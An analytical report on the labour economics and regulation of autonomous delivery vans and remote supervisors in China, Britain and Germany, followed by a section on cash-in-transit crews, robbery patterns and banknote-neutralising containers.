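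A cost claim can also compare vans with vans rather than with drivers. Southern Metropolis Daily reported that after a JD depot in Longgang district started running at night, its vans went from three trips a day to five and the operating cost per van fell by about 20 per cent. A van that works longer hours should cost more in total, so the figure probably means cost per trip. If so, the daily operating cost per van rose by about a third.

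Sidewalk robots also incur the wages of the people who recover them. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, the most successful navigation method earned $2.44 a run and lost $28.40, mostly through estimated injuries, damage, repairs and refunds. The formula for operating costs omits recovery wages. One run in five needed a recovery, so if each took half an hour at $20 an hour, wages would add $2 a run, which is most of the revenue. At one recovery per 100 runs, which is probably closer to the rate in a commercial fleet, they would add only 10 cents.

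### Vacancies and shuttle runs

Delivery companies argue that vans take over work that couriers dislike or that nobody will do. In *Logistics growth driven by smart systems* (Luo, 2026), Zhang Fan, a courier in Shenzhen, says he used to travel nearly six kilometres each way, four times a day, to collect parcels. Vans now bring them to a point a few hundred metres away, which saves him more than 40 km of travel a day. At the JD depot in Longgang, couriers used to start unloading and sorting at 6 am. Now the vans arrive overnight, night-shift staff sort the parcels, and couriers can start up to an hour later.

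The argument that autonomous vans fill vacancies rather than take jobs is strongest in remote places. In Dengkou, fewer young people want delivery jobs, according to Xinhua. In Xinjiang, vans carry two or three parcels at a time to villages 60 km away. These trips would lose money with a driver, so the vans aren't taking anyone's job if nobody would otherwise make the deliveries.

SF's manager in Qingdao says that autonomous vans will not replace couriers, because the vans only move parcels between depots, stations and couriers' areas. But some people drive those routes for a living. The courier company J&T used to need full-time drivers working in shifts to move the volume that its five vans now carry to villages around Juye. It now needs two sorters to load the vans.

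Couriers may gain more. The manager of the Longgang depot says that couriers there have several extra hours a day to serve customers and that their incomes have risen. They earn the extra money by carrying more parcels to customers' doors, the part of the job the vans cannot do.

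## What the law requires of remote supervisors

In March 2026, Shenzhen became the first Chinese city to let driverless delivery vans use its roads at night, as 沈 (2026) reported in *热财经｜央视点赞！172台无人配送车在深圳上夜班*. The change allows vans to reach the Longgang depot before dawn. By the end of July, the city had 437 night routes, up from two, and a night fleet of 172 vans.

Legal rules can determine whether someone must ride in a vehicle or watch it remotely, how many vehicles that person may handle and what training they need. Other rules determine who is liable after a crash and what the company must report. The rules in China, Britain and Germany differ greatly, partly because these countries put the vehicles in different legal categories.

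### Who has to be aboard

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) sets national rules that depend on the type of vehicle. A bus or coach must have a driver or a "safety officer" on board. A freight vehicle must have a safety officer on board "in principle". A taxi can operate without one on board if it is fully autonomous and the city government approves, but the company must then have at least one remote safety officer for every three taxis.

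The guidelines contain no such remote option for freight. The words "in principle" leave room for exceptions, but the guidelines don't set out who can grant one or on what conditions. A haulage company therefore can't adopt the taxi ratio and assume it complies.

Even the exception for taxis is narrow, because the guidelines take their terms from a national standard in which "highly" automated means Level 4 and "fully" automated means Level 5. Read literally, they require a safety officer in every Level 4 taxi and allow remote supervision only for Level 5 cars, which can drive anywhere and which no company sells. Apollo Go's robotaxis in Wuhan already run with nobody at the wheel, so local authorities must be reading the guidelines loosely or relying on other rules. The guidelines are a trial version, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published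 an English translation dated October 2025, had found no final version.

China nevertheless has tens of thousands of delivery vans with nobody aboard, probably because the guidelines don't cover most of them. The guidelines apply to vehicles that the industry authorities have approved as motor vehicles and that have ordinary registration and number plates, but cities tend to put small delivery vans in a different category.

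Beijing's trial measures regulate delivery vehicles like "non-motor vehicles", a category that includes bicycles. The vehicles must use the non-motor lane and stay at or below 15 km/h. If something blocks that lane, such as a parked lorry, they can use the neighbouring motor lane but must return promptly. They can be at most 3 metres long, 1.1 metres wide and 1.7 metres high. The Qingdao vans would not qualify, because their cargo space alone is larger than the 5.6 cubic metres these limits allow for the whole vehicle.

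A company that moves from small vans to lorries may therefore need a person in each vehicle. An armoured cash van would almost certainly also count as a motor vehicle, so under the national guidelines it would in principle need a safety officer aboard, regardless of the separate rules on guards.

Britain takes almost the opposite approach. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) is guidance for companies that want to use vehicles without a safety driver. Vehicles that need one do not qualify. The law firm Jones Day, in *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads*, calls the scheme the first lawful route to fully driverless commercial operation in Great Britain. A company needs vehicle approval, registration, an official listing of the vehicle as self-driving and, in most cases, a "vehicle special order", which exempts it from rules it can't meet, such as a 1986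 regulation against leaving motor vehicles unattended.

The scheme covers freight as well as passengers, and freight companies don't need the extra permit required for taxi and bus services. But according to the guidance, designs without a driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get approval under the current routes. A typical Chinese delivery van is designed this way, so the first British freight pilots are more likely to use ordinary vans with an empty driver's seat.

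Cities can also require a person to stay near the vehicle. In December 2017, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors restricted sidewalk robots to testing under permit, with no more than three per company and nine in the whole city. Each had to have a human operator within 30 feet (about nine metres). A company that must send an attendant with every robot saves no labour, so such a rule permits research but makes a delivery business pointless.

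### Watching without driving

British law treats constant supervision as a sign that a vehicle can't drive itself. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in driving", as the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) explains. A company could not argue that its van is safe because someone in a control room is always ready to stop it.

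Remote assistance is still permitted in the pilots, but the Department for Transport wants evidence that it is "limited to advice only". An operator could approve a path around a double-parked lorry but could not steer the van along it. The distinction is less clear when an assistant sends a vehicle outside its operational design domain. Shi and colleagues argue that the assistant must then watch the vehicle until it is back inside. If the assistant must also be ready to stop the van, this starts to resemble the monitoring that disqualifies a vehicle. A cautious company would probably keep its vans within their domain and have them wait for the lorry to leave.

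In Britain, the operator must be able to detect problems during a journey, including problems with the load. The load requirement is unusual because most traffic law covers the driving and leaves responsibility for the goods to their owner.

Germany has separate rules for Level 4 vehicles and remote driving. The Road Traffic Act covers Level 4 vehicles and their technical supervisors, who act mainly at the vehicle's request and do not have to watch the road continuously. Remote driving has had its own rules since 1 December 2025, when a federal transport ministry ordinance took effect (Bundesministerium für Verkehr, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge*, 2025).

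A remote driver under the ordinance must pay attention continuously, and the workstation must monitor whether they do. If the driver leaves the seat, the vehicle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. If the driver is inattentive, the workstation warns them, and the vehicle stops if they don't react. Remote drivers must also pass a breath test for alcohol before starting work.

The ordinance leaves the rules on technical supervisors unchanged. Germany's car industry association, the VDA, thinks the ordinance and those rules together could let a technical supervisor carry out manoeuvres by remote driving. A delivery company might want that for a van stuck in unmarked roadworks, but it would presumably have to meet both sets of requirements.

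Shenzhen also monitors driverless vans from outside the company. According to 沈, every driverless van in the city sends 42 kinds of operating data to a municipal platform in real time. The platform's software checks for 17 kinds of risk event, including abnormal stops, departures from the route and lost goods, and alerts the transport authority and the company at the same time.

The platform's main advantage is that it can detect problems that a van's own software misses. For example, position data alone can show that a van has been standing in a junction for ten minutes. Position data would be less useful in a case like the one in Xianyang, where the van kept to its route while dragging a scooter. The platform could catch that only if it also received the van's collision signal and treated it as a risk event. The city has not published the full list of risk events or the rate of false alarms,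 so it's hard to judge how well the software works.

The night fleet also still drives fairly little, about 40,000 km a month, or 7.5 km per van per night. A platform that can handle this load might produce far more alerts than anyone can read once the vans work all night.

### Vehicles per supervisor

China's requirement of at least one remote safety officer for every three taxis is the clearest supervision ratio in these laws. If an officer costs as much as a driver, the rule limits savings on driving staff to two-thirds, however good the software becomes.

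Beijing starts with a stricter rule for delivery vans. The company must name one driver for each van, but the measures also require the pilot districts to adjust the ratio of vans to drivers as needed. A district can therefore relax the one-to-one ratio without waiting for the city to change the rules. The named driver may not always be on duty. If a van runs day and night, someone else must be watching the company's remote assistance platform while the named driver sleeps.

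The German ordinance forbids a remote driver from driving two vehicles at once. This rule does not limit the size of the fleet, because one person could drive a van through roadworks, hand it back to its automated driving system and then help another van. The company must have "sufficient" remote drivers for its operation and document this, but the ordinance gives no number.

The British pilot guidance calls for plans that specify how much remote support the vehicles need, but it sets no fixed ratio of supervisors to vehicles. It includes the number of vehicles among the factors that make a deployment riskier and warrant more evidence on security.

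| Rules | Person aboard | Remote staff |
|---|---|---|
| China, freight by motor vehicle | A safety officer, "in principle" | No remote option specified |
| China, fully autonomous taxis | Not if the city approves | At least one officer per three taxis |
| Beijing, small delivery vans | No | One named driver per van, which districts can adjust |
| Shenzhen, night deliveries | No | A response online within five minutes and on site within 15 |
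| Britain, pilot scheme | No | No fixed ratio, and advice only |
| Germany, remote driving | Only if the authority requires a safety driver for a time | One vehicle at a time per remote driver |

### Training and location

Germany has the most detailed requirements for remote drivers. They must be at least 21, have held the right class of licence for three years without a break, and meet the medical standards for drivers who carry passengers. Anyone with more than three penalty points is automatically unsuitable. Remote drivers must also be employees of the vehicle's registered keeper, which seems to prevent a delivery company from hiring an agency to drive its vans.

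The training must cover 11 subjects, including the causes of transmission delay, motion sickness from screens, and how to take over a vehicle and hand it back, but the ordinance sets no minimum hours or kilometres. Vay's trainees in Las Vegas made most of their improvement over the first 400 km, so a course could cover all 11 subjects and still produce a driver who brakes too late. The ordinance may do more to prevent this by requiring the keeper to check each driver's competence regularly, on real trips or in a simulator, and by requiring controls that help the driver feel brake pressure and steering resistance.

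According to its entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister, the VDA lobbied for the draft ordinance to ease the requirements for remote drivers and to allow approval by vehicle type instead of one vehicle at a time. The final ordinance still requires a permit for each vehicle, though a company can apply for identical vehicles together.

China's national guidelines require safety officers to know the routes, understand the automated driving system and be able to take control in an emergency. Companies must retrain them when the driving functions change. Having to know the routes makes it harder to run one large control room for many cities, the arrangement that would save the most staff.

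Beijing's rules divide the work between a driver and a "safety specialist". The driver must have a driving licence and be able to control the van both on site and remotely. The safety specialist handles rescues at the scene and must know basic first aid. Few other rules cover the possibility that someone will have to go out to the van.

Britain leaves more to the company. Applicant companies must assess the risks of each job and show that they have suitable training, working hours, fatigue plans and background checks. They need stricter controls for staff who can influence how a vehicle drives than for those who only answer customers' calls. This is sensible, since one dishonest operator with access to a whole fleet could do far more harm than one bad driver. These controls would matter even more for vans that carry valuables.

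The law may also restrict where remote staff work. In Germany, the remote driver and the workstation must both be physically in the country. This puts them within reach of the German police and courts, but prevents a company from covering the night shift from another time zone. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, devoted a chapter of its advice on remote driving to driving from abroad, including the problem of holding foreign operations accountable. Under the pilot guidance, companies should say where their remote staff will be and consider the security of the site, including local crime and the policy on working from home.

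### A legal limit on delay

The German ordinance also limits delay in the connection. The time for a picture to travel from the camera to the driver's screen, plus the time for a command to reach the vehicle's controls, must normally total no more than 0.2 seconds. The equipment that Cauchi and colleagues tested in Modena would be at about that limit, with almost no margin on a busy network.

If the delay exceeds the limit, the workstation must warn the driver and calculate a lower speed:

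adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 ÷ measured delay in seconds

A van travelling at 50 km/h with a delay of 0.25 seconds must slow to 40 km/h, so that it goes no farther during the delay than it would at 50 km/h with a delay of 0.2 seconds. If the delay is still too long when the van reaches 40 km/h, the workstation repeats the calculation and lowers the speed to 32 km/h, then to about 26. A connection that stays slightly too slow therefore keeps slowing the van until it is barely moving.

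This is stricter than keeping the driver's overall stopping distance constant. If the delay doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, the German formula requires a van travelling at 40 km/h to slow to 20 km/h. If the formula also allowed for a one-second human reaction, the van could travel at 34 km/h and still cover no more ground before braking than it did with the shorter delay. The German rule requires lower speeds, but a computer can apply it without estimating how alert the driver is.

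Remotely driven vehicles may not exceed 80 km/h and must have automatic emergency braking. If the connection fails, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself without endangering other road users. Brettin and colleagues proposed much the same principle but thought that a system able to do this properly would amount to Level 4 automation. The ordinance accepts simpler technology. A vehicle that can only brake in its lane might satisfy the inspectors on a quiet road, but simulations by Brettin and colleagues suggest that it could still cause a rear-end collision in city traffic.

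### Who answers for a crash

Under German law, a remote driver is the vehicle's driver while they are controlling it or are supposed to be, so they cannot escape responsibility by letting go of the wheel. The vehicle's insurance must also cover the remote driver's liability.

Beijing similarly requires a van's named driver to accept the penalty if the van breaks a traffic rule, even when its software made the mistake. After an accident, the police can hold the driver or the company responsible. The penalty rule makes enforcement easier for the police and gives the driver a strong reason to watch the van. But the rule becomes unfair if a district allows one driver to take on ten vans, because nobody can prevent all ten from jumping a red light.

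The company must also carry at least 3 million yuan of liability insurance for each van. If a van is even partly to blame for a crash that causes death or serious injury, the authorities must withdraw its permit.

Responsibility can be spread across several firms. In a Longgang pilot that 沈 describes, Neolix supplies the vans and is primarily responsible for the system's safety. Another company owns the vans, the haulage platform Lalamove (货拉拉) finds the orders, a bus company maintains and looks after the vans, and the government monitors the data. These roles are clear on an ordinary night, but it is less clear who should pay if Neolix's software stops a van in a dangerous place and the bus company takes too long to reach it.

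Britain plans to divide legal responsibility between two roles, which one company can hold together. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the developer or manufacturer, will be responsible for whether the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. A licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" will oversee journeys with nobody in charge on board. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the licensing rules must aim to give that operator general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the journey. The self-driving entity would have to account for a van that misreads a traffic light, and the operator for one that stops on a level crossing and gets no answer to its request for help.

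The law firm Weightmans says in *Driverless trucks and vans* that freight companies cannot assume the software developer will carry all the responsibility. It notes that British road haulage has traditionally relied on the driver to check the vehicle and respond to hazards. Someone at the company will have to take over those checks. In *Automated Vehicles Act*, the law firm Shoosmiths expects a robust assessment of operators, who will need a good reputation, sound finances and the ability to deal with problems during a journey.

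The detailed requirements are still missing. The Act lets regulators attach conditions to an individual operator's licence, which could include a staffing level or a response time. However, the government was collecting evidence on the licensing rules until March 2026, and it expects the remaining parts of the Act to come into force in late 2027. Until then, the pilots rely on conditions in each vehicle special order and on insurance that covers accidents while the vehicle is driving itself.

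The Law Commission proposed a separate licence for organisations that drive vehicles remotely, and it would be a criminal offence for them to do so without one. A company whose delivery fleet used both remote assistance and remote driving could need two licences, and the Commission looked at how to avoid making such companies prove the same things twice.

### Recording and reporting

After a crash, investigators need to know whether the software or a person was in control. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's guidelines require a vehicle to keep data from at least the 90 seconds before an accident or a failure of the automated driving system. The data must include the control mode, what the vehicle detected, outside video and any remote commands it received. Such data could have shown whether an operator or the software drove a van into wet concrete in the viral videos.

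Beijing's measures also require a recording of the 30 seconds after the event, and the company must keep the data for at least a year. Thirty seconds would have covered all of the Cruise dragging incident but not the one in Xianyang. A better rule would require recording to continue until a person confirmed the vehicle was safe.

Beijing also requires a quarterly report on how often people had to take over from the automated driving system and why. Seven American companies refused to give Senator Markey similar information. The Beijing reports go to the district authorities, so they don't help outsiders compare companies.

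Companies running pilot schemes in Britain must give notice of a safety-relevant event, such as a collision or traffic offence, within 24 hours of learning about it, and send a fuller report within 30 days. They have 72 hours to give notice of a cyberattack. Under the guidance, the time limit runs from when the company has "knowledge of the occurrence", which may cause arguments about whose knowledge counts. After the Cruise crash, remote staff were watching hours before senior managers discussed the dragging of the pedestrian. If a remote operator's knowledge counts as the company's, the 24 hours begin almost immediately; otherwise, a company with poor internal communication gets more time.

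A reporting deadline also does little good if the company leaves out the worst part of what happened, as Californian officials said Cruise did. Under the British Act, regulators will be able to prosecute companies that mislead them about safety. The Law Commission also wanted remote-driving organisations to have a "duty of candour", an obligation to volunteer safety information.

German companies must give stored data to the authorities that need it and to people with a legal claim after a crash. Without this right, a cyclist hit by a remotely driven van would have no way to find out how long the delay was or what the driver could see.

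### A ratio or a response time

A fixed ratio is practical to enforce because an inspector can check it by counting people and vehicles. The company cannot avoid scrutiny by citing confidential request rates or optimistic forecasts. A generous ratio also provides spare staff for a power cut or a snowstorm.

But a fixed ratio can require far more people than the work does. In the illustrative fleet, 60 vans each need three minutes of help every two hours. The Chinese taxi ratio would require 20 people on duty, each busy for four and a half minutes an hour, although three people could answer 98 per cent of requests within five minutes. To cover the day and night with the shifts used earlier, the company would need about 97 employees instead of 15.

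The same ratio could also be too lax. If each van needed 20 minutes of remote driving every hour, the 20 people would have no time to spare, and vans would queue whenever several needed help together. Judged by the ratio alone, the two cases would look equally safe. The ratio also gives a company no reward for improving its software, since it requires as many supervisors for a van that never needs help as for one that is always stuck.

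The law can instead impose a performance duty, which sets the required result and leaves staffing to the company. Shenzhen does this with its response times for night deliveries. Three operators in the illustrative fleet would rarely miss the five-minute limit for online responses, but no practical number of staff can guarantee that every van gets an answer in time. The rule therefore needs to specify what share of requests may miss the limit.

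A response time limit also needs a clear definition of a response. If clicking "accept" counts, an operator can meet the target without moving the van. A single limit takes no account of where the van has stopped. A company can also meet its target over the year as a whole but fail on the one evening when the traffic lights go out. A fivefold surge in requests would overwhelm the three operators, while the 20 required by the taxi ratio could easily handle it.

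Regulators offer little evidence for either approach. The Chinese guidelines don't explain the figure of three taxis per officer, and they cite none of the research on operators' workload. Beijing requires some evidence before vans can make commercial deliveries, but not much. Vans of the same model must have driven themselves for 240 hours or 1,000 km on the roads in question without breaking a traffic law or being mainly to blame for an accident. At 15 km/h, 1,000 km takes 67 hours. By the rule of thumb for trials without failures, 1,000 km without such an event is compatible with a true rate as high as one every 333 km.

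Germany requires each company that uses remote driving to fund independent research into how it affects traffic and the remote drivers, and whether the ordinance's requirements are suitable. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration, and the ordinance expires at the end of November 2030. The government will therefore have final reports only for vehicles registered by November 2027 when it has to decide what comes next, though there are interim reports every year.

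Switzerland did some of its research first, through a project for the federal roads office to define and validate minimum requirements for remote operation systems. *Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge* (Zumkehr, Scherwey and Hanachi, 2026) describes the project, which began in April 2023 and published its report in February 2025. The partners included universities, a vehicle test centre and Loxo, a company that develops driverless delivery vehicles. This gave the regulator access to practical experience, but Loxo had an interest in the outcome.

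It is probably best to start with a strict ratio and relax it as an operator shows that its supervisors can respond quickly, including in emergency drills. Beijing's measures already let districts adjust the ratio but don't specify what evidence would justify a change. Shenzhen may be better placed to use a performance duty. If its platform records when each van stops and when it moves again, the city can measure delays itself instead of relying on the company's reports.

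## What the crew of a cash vehicle does

Like the supervisor of a parcel van, a cash crew has to keep its van moving, but it does much of its work while the van is parked. The South African security company Fidelity claims to make about 29,000 pickups a day on 942 routes, according to Engineering News' *Clean record for Fidelity Services’ new-tech cash-in-transit vehicles*. That is about 31 stops per route, and at each one somebody has to leave the van, enter the premises and come back with the money.

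### Loading, driving and parking

A round begins in a vault under "dual custody", which means two people must take part in each step so that neither can get at the money alone. The Government of India requires this in *The Private Security Agencies (Private Security to Cash Transportation Activities) Rules, 2018*, a model for the rules that Indian states write themselves. In the van, staff chain each cash box to the floor, and its locks need separate keys held by different custodians, the crew members who handle the money. No van may carry more than 50 million rupees on a trip, which limits the loss if the other safeguards fail.

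These precautions protect the money from the crew as well as from robbers. The Indian government cites internal fraud among its reasons for the rules. Agencies must check each recruit's police record, home address, former employers and credit history, and insure themselves against the recruit's dishonesty. Crew members therefore watch the street and also one another. Electronics can do some of this work, and the rules call for a camera in the cabin and one-time combination locks on cash machines.

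On the road, one person drives and the others look out for trouble. Indian crews learn to recognise criminals who tail them in another vehicle. An automated driving system tracks nearby vehicles to avoid hitting them, but it would need additional software to detect that the same motorbike has been behind the van since it left the vault.

Control rooms also monitor cash vans remotely. Indian agencies must monitor every van throughout its trip. *Regulation (EU) No 1214/2011* (2011), which covers cross-border transport of euro cash, requires a company's control centre to be able to locate its vans continuously. A crew that enters a country where guards may not carry guns must lock its guns in a strong-box, which opens only after the control centre has checked the van's position and intervened remotely. Cash companies therefore had remote monitoring well before most driverless delivery fleets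 existed.

Parking is a driving task that also affects security, so crews want the walk to the door to be as short as possible. In Britain, this forces many of them to park illegally, according to Security Buyer's *Government Commitment in the Continued Fight Against CVIT*. An industry association estimates that Russian cash vans received 16,806 parking fines, worth about 31 million roubles, in the year from spring 2023. The estimate appears in the Bank of Russia's *Развитие и регулирование рынка инкассации и перевозки наличных денег* (2024), a consultation paper on the cash-transport market.

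An automated driving system that obeys the traffic code would park in the legal space nearest the premises, which might be round the corner. The Bank of Russia has suggested letting cash vans stop briefly beside the premises. This would help an automated van more than one with a human crew, because a crew can already park illegally and pay the fine.

### At the stop and under attack

At the stop, a crew member carries the cash across the pavement while others guard the route or stay with the van. At a shop, the crew and the shop staff both sign for the sealed bags, so that if a bag is short, the company knows who held it and when.

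Servicing a cash machine takes longer. A custodian opens its safe, swaps the cassettes that hold the notes and records what went in and came out. Customers told the Bank of Russia that careless servicing by cash companies puts machines out of order.

The crew also has to respond to attacks. Indian training covers raising the alarm, calling for help, using weapons, protecting the team and the load, driving away, and evacuating the injured. European crews on cross-border work learn "offensive and defensive driving techniques". A driver who sees an ambush ahead can reverse, mount the kerb or push past a car blocking the road, whereas an automated driving system would normally stop, which is what the robbers want.

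| Task | Is it driving? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Loading at the vault | No | Two people who check each other |
| Travelling between stops | Yes | Nothing |
| Watching for followers | No | Suspicion and local knowledge |
| Parking | Yes | A judgement about the risk of the walk |
| Cross-pavement carry | No | Someone to walk, lift and keep watch |
| Servicing a cash machine | No | Access to the safe and manual skill |
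| Signing for custody | No | Someone who can accept responsibility |
| Responding to attack | Partly | Raising the alarm, defence and first aid |

### Where robbers strike

Robbers can attack the van on the road or the person walking to and from it. South African gangs often attack the van. *How cash in transit industry plans to decrease attacks in 2026* (Ngema, 2026) describes an attack in Roodepoort in which an oncoming Mercedes rammed a cash van and overturned it. More robbers arrived and blew the van open, while others exchanged fire with a security officer who had been following in an escort car. The robbers got the money even though the van had a driver and an armed escort.

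The Cash-in-Transit Association of South Africa (Citasa), a trade body, counted 180 robberies between 1 January and 21 December 2025, 13 per cent fewer than in the same period of 2024. Its head, Grant Clark, said that ramming and shooting at armoured vehicles remained a dominant method, but gave no percentage (Ngema, 2025, *Cash-in-transit robberies drop in 2025, but violent tactics on the rise*). The company Fidelity says successful attacks on its vehicles fell by 23 per cent and cross-pavement robberies by 12.5 per cent, but these changes in its own figures don't show which kind is more common.

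Police figures for the end of 2025 look less encouraging, with 37 robberies from October to December, up from 29 a year earlier but well below the 60 in the same months of 2021, according to the South African Police Service's *Police Recorded Crime Statistics*. Police count a robbery only if the cash company had already taken control of the money, while Citasa also counts cases where the company was only present. The acting police minister later reported a significant fall in robberies for April to June 2026, according to SAnews' *Notable decreases recorded in some contact crime categories* (2026).

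Attacks have also fallen over the long run, but unevenly. They peaked at 467 in 2006/07, fell to 278 in 2016 and rose to 378 in 2017, according to Engineering News' *Rising attacks on cash-carrying vans pose threat to economy* (2018).

The risk on any single collection is small. Fidelity alone claims more than 630,000 collections a month, or about 7.6 million a year. Even if no other company collected cash, 180 robberies would mean one for every 42,000 collections. But a crew that makes 31 stops a day makes 42,000 in a little over five working years, so the risk over a career is considerable.

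Most robberies and attacks on couriers in Britain happen as the couriers cross the pavement, according to Security Buyer's account of SaferCash, the industry's intelligence service, though the account gives no percentage. SaferCash's attack totals are old, but they show a rapid fall, from 751 in 2010 to 460 in 2011, according to GIT Sicherheit's *UK* (2012), and to 270 in 2013, according to Vigilance's *Cash in transit attacks reach an all time low* (2014). In 2011, 144 crew members were attacked, and their injuries came from shootings, stabbings and beatings, according to Security Buyer's *Statistics show threats still remain against cash-in-transit couriers*.

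Australia seems closer to Britain. The Australian Institute of Criminology used South African research from 2008 to distinguish cross-pavement attacks from "heists" on moving vehicles, and noted that heists were uncommon in Australia.

The Bank of Russia considers the "pavement risk", an armed attack while the crew leaves the van or returns to it, significant for as long as parking restrictions remain. Many Russian cash companies repeated this concern in the bank's consultation, according to its report, *Отчет об итогах публичного обсуждения доклада* (2025).

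Automated driving would therefore leave the most dangerous part of a British round almost unchanged, since somebody would still have to carry the cash across the pavement. In South Africa, where robbers ram, shoot at and blow up cash vehicles, it could at least take one person out of the vehicle, even if the van were no harder to rob.

### Who the law puts in the van

India requires the largest crew. Every cash van must carry at least five people: a driver, two armed guards and two custodians. At least one armed guard must stay with the van at all times, including during loading, meals and toilet breaks. The Government of Odisha's *Odisha Private Security Agencies (Private Security to Cash Transportation Activities) Rules, 2019* (2019) repeat the requirement for guards in state law and allow more guards if the sum, the insurer, the client or the terrain requires them. The Reserve Bank of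 India also expects banks' contractors to use vans with seats for two custodians and two armed guards besides the driver.

The Indian rules require a driver aboard as a separate member of the crew, so a company that automated the driving would still need someone in the van with that title. If the government dropped the post, automation could cut the minimum crew only from five to four.

The European regulation instead defines security staff as employees instructed to drive the vehicle "or to protect its contents", and sets a minimum number of them per vehicle. Under this definition, none of them has to be a driver, so two guards could ride in an automated van and satisfy the crew rule, although the van would still have to comply with traffic law.

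| Transport | Minimum crew | Separate driver required |
|---|---|---|
| India, secured cash van | 5 | Yes |
| EU cross-border, notes in a fully armoured van without neutralisation | 3 | No |
| EU cross-border, notes with neutralisation | 2 | No |
| EU cross-border, coins only | 2 | No |

A European company that already uses the minimum crew would therefore not need fewer people if driving were automated. The former driver could watch the street instead of driving, which might make the round safer.

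A remote driver probably doesn't count towards the two required staff. A company could argue otherwise because the definition includes anyone instructed to drive the van, but other articles refer to the staff "in" the vehicle, and armoured vans must carry a bulletproof vest for each staff member on board. The regulation seems to allow a van without a driver but still require staff on board.

It also applies only to cross-border trips between euro-area countries, so a van that never leaves Spain follows Spanish law. Each country decides which of the arrangements to allow, within limits that depend partly on its domestic rules.

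Britain's national code of practice for cash transport, BS 7872, covers crime prevention and crew welfare. According to Professional Security's *Revised CIT code of practice*, the latest revision is the first since 2011. Russia's central bank sets rules for banks' own crews, but other carriers need no licence. Companies that answered its consultation wanted compulsory licensing, with requirements for the make-up of crews.

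The law also limits when cash vans can work. Indian crews may not load cash machines after 9 pm in towns or 6 pm in the countryside, and most cross-border euro transport must take place between 6 am and 10 pm. Under these rules, an automated cash van could not run all night as Shenzhen's parcel vans do.

### How a container can replace a guard

Under the regulation, a European company can reduce the crew of a fully armoured van from three to two if it installs a banknote neutralisation system. With the system, it can also use an unarmoured van with a crew of two.

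Such a system has to protect the notes continuously, all the way from a secured area to the delivery point. Before the trip, staff in a secured area program the times and places at which the container may open, and the crew can't change them afterwards. Sensors and software constantly check for anything abnormal, including an opening at the wrong time or place, and immediately set off the ink, chemicals or small pyrotechnic charge. Some systems have a delay before they act, and the crew can restart it once.

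Test laboratories must try to get past the container's defences by cutting its power, breaking into it, smashing it with tools such as a sledgehammer, slicing it rapidly, submerging it, and exposing it to extreme heat and cold, for example in an oven and in liquid nitrogen. The container passes if the testers can't reach the notes and its mechanism still works, or if they can't reach the notes without setting the mechanism off. Tests with firearms, chemicals and electromagnetic surges are optional. The list doesn't include explosives by name, although South African robbers use them on vans.

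The system must irreversibly spoil all the notes, in a way that anyone holding one would recognise. Ink has to cover at least 20 per cent of both sides of each note, or 10 per cent if the notes are in security bags. The laboratory then tries to wash the ink off, immediately and after 24 hours. The system has to pass the tests again every five years.

The container can replace a guard because it attacks the robber's reward:

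expected haul = chance of getting away with the container × share of notes still usable × value of the notes

A guard reduces the robber's chance of escaping with the money. If an extra guard halves that chance, the expected haul from a €50,000 robbery also halves. A container that spoils the notes in 95 out of 100 robberies reduces the expected haul by 95 per cent without a gunfight, even if the robber escapes every time.

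Making stolen notes worthless deters robbers only if they know about it. The regulation therefore requires clear markings on the containers and vans, except for unarmoured vans that look like ordinary vehicles, whose crews wear no uniform. A robber who doesn't know may still attack, and the crew then faces the same danger as if the notes kept their value.

The other weak point is the moment when the container is allowed to open, because a robber waiting inside the shop may find the notes unprotected. "End-to-end" systems remove this weakness by keeping the notes out of the crew's reach for the whole trip, which for a cash machine lasts until the cassette is inside. Countries can require such systems for machines away from bank premises.

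South African companies already use devices that mark cash with dye while crews carry it to or from the van, according to ProtectionWeb (2025). Nhlanhla Mkhwanazi, the police commissioner of KwaZulu-Natal, wants similar protection for cash inside the van. He told Ngema that robbers would be discouraged if bombing a vehicle destroyed the money. His appeal suggests that much of the cash in these vans is still unprotected in this way.

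### Sberbank's smaller crews

Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, went further than the European rules allow because it wanted protection that would make robbery pointless. A. N. Novikov, who ran its cash-collection service, explained why in *Спецконтейнеры инкассации*, a presentation with figures for October 2017. Since 2000, robbers had attacked the bank's crews 14 times, killed 12 employees, wounded seven and stolen more than 313 million roubles. Another six employees suffered injuries and one disappeared.

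It also wanted to save money. Novikov expected a container to cost much less than the wages it replaced. In a later presentation, *Опыт использования спецконтейнеров*, he said that each container paid for itself within six months and that the cost of a collection had fallen by 29 per cent.

The bank tested several foreign models in the North Caucasus and chose a Swedish one, which weighed 10 kg and used a tiny explosion to release the ink. Large-scale use began in 2010. Crews then became smaller:

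| Year | One person | Two people | Three people | Average crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.0 |
| 2012 | 0% | 30% | 70% | 2.7 |
| October 2017 | Not stated | 37.7% | Presumably most of the rest | About 2.6 |
| 2018 | 10% | 85% | 5% | 1.95 |

Novikov's later presentation contrasts a crew of three in 2009 with collection by one person in 2019. His chart for 2018 shows that lone collectors were still only a tenth of the crews. Collection by one person had become possible, but the normal crew had only shrunk from three people to two.

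The share of two-person crews also more than doubled between October 2017 and 2018. The bank may have reorganised very quickly, or the two presentations may count different things. Their productivity figures don't fit the crew sizes either. If every crew did as much work as a crew of three had done, productivity per person would have risen by about 14 per cent by October 2017 and about 54 per cent by 2018. Novikov claimed 45 per cent in the earlier presentation and 12 per cent in the later one. He may have changed the baseline or the definition, but neither figure is a safe forecast for another company.

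### Did the containers stop the robberies?

Novikov said that nobody had attacked a crew on a route with containers since 2010. This is encouraging, but robberies were already rare, with 14 in nearly 18 years, or about 0.8 a year. If the containers had no effect and covered an average of a third of the routes between 2010 and October 2017, Sberbank should have expected about two attacks on those routes, with about a one-in-eight chance of none.

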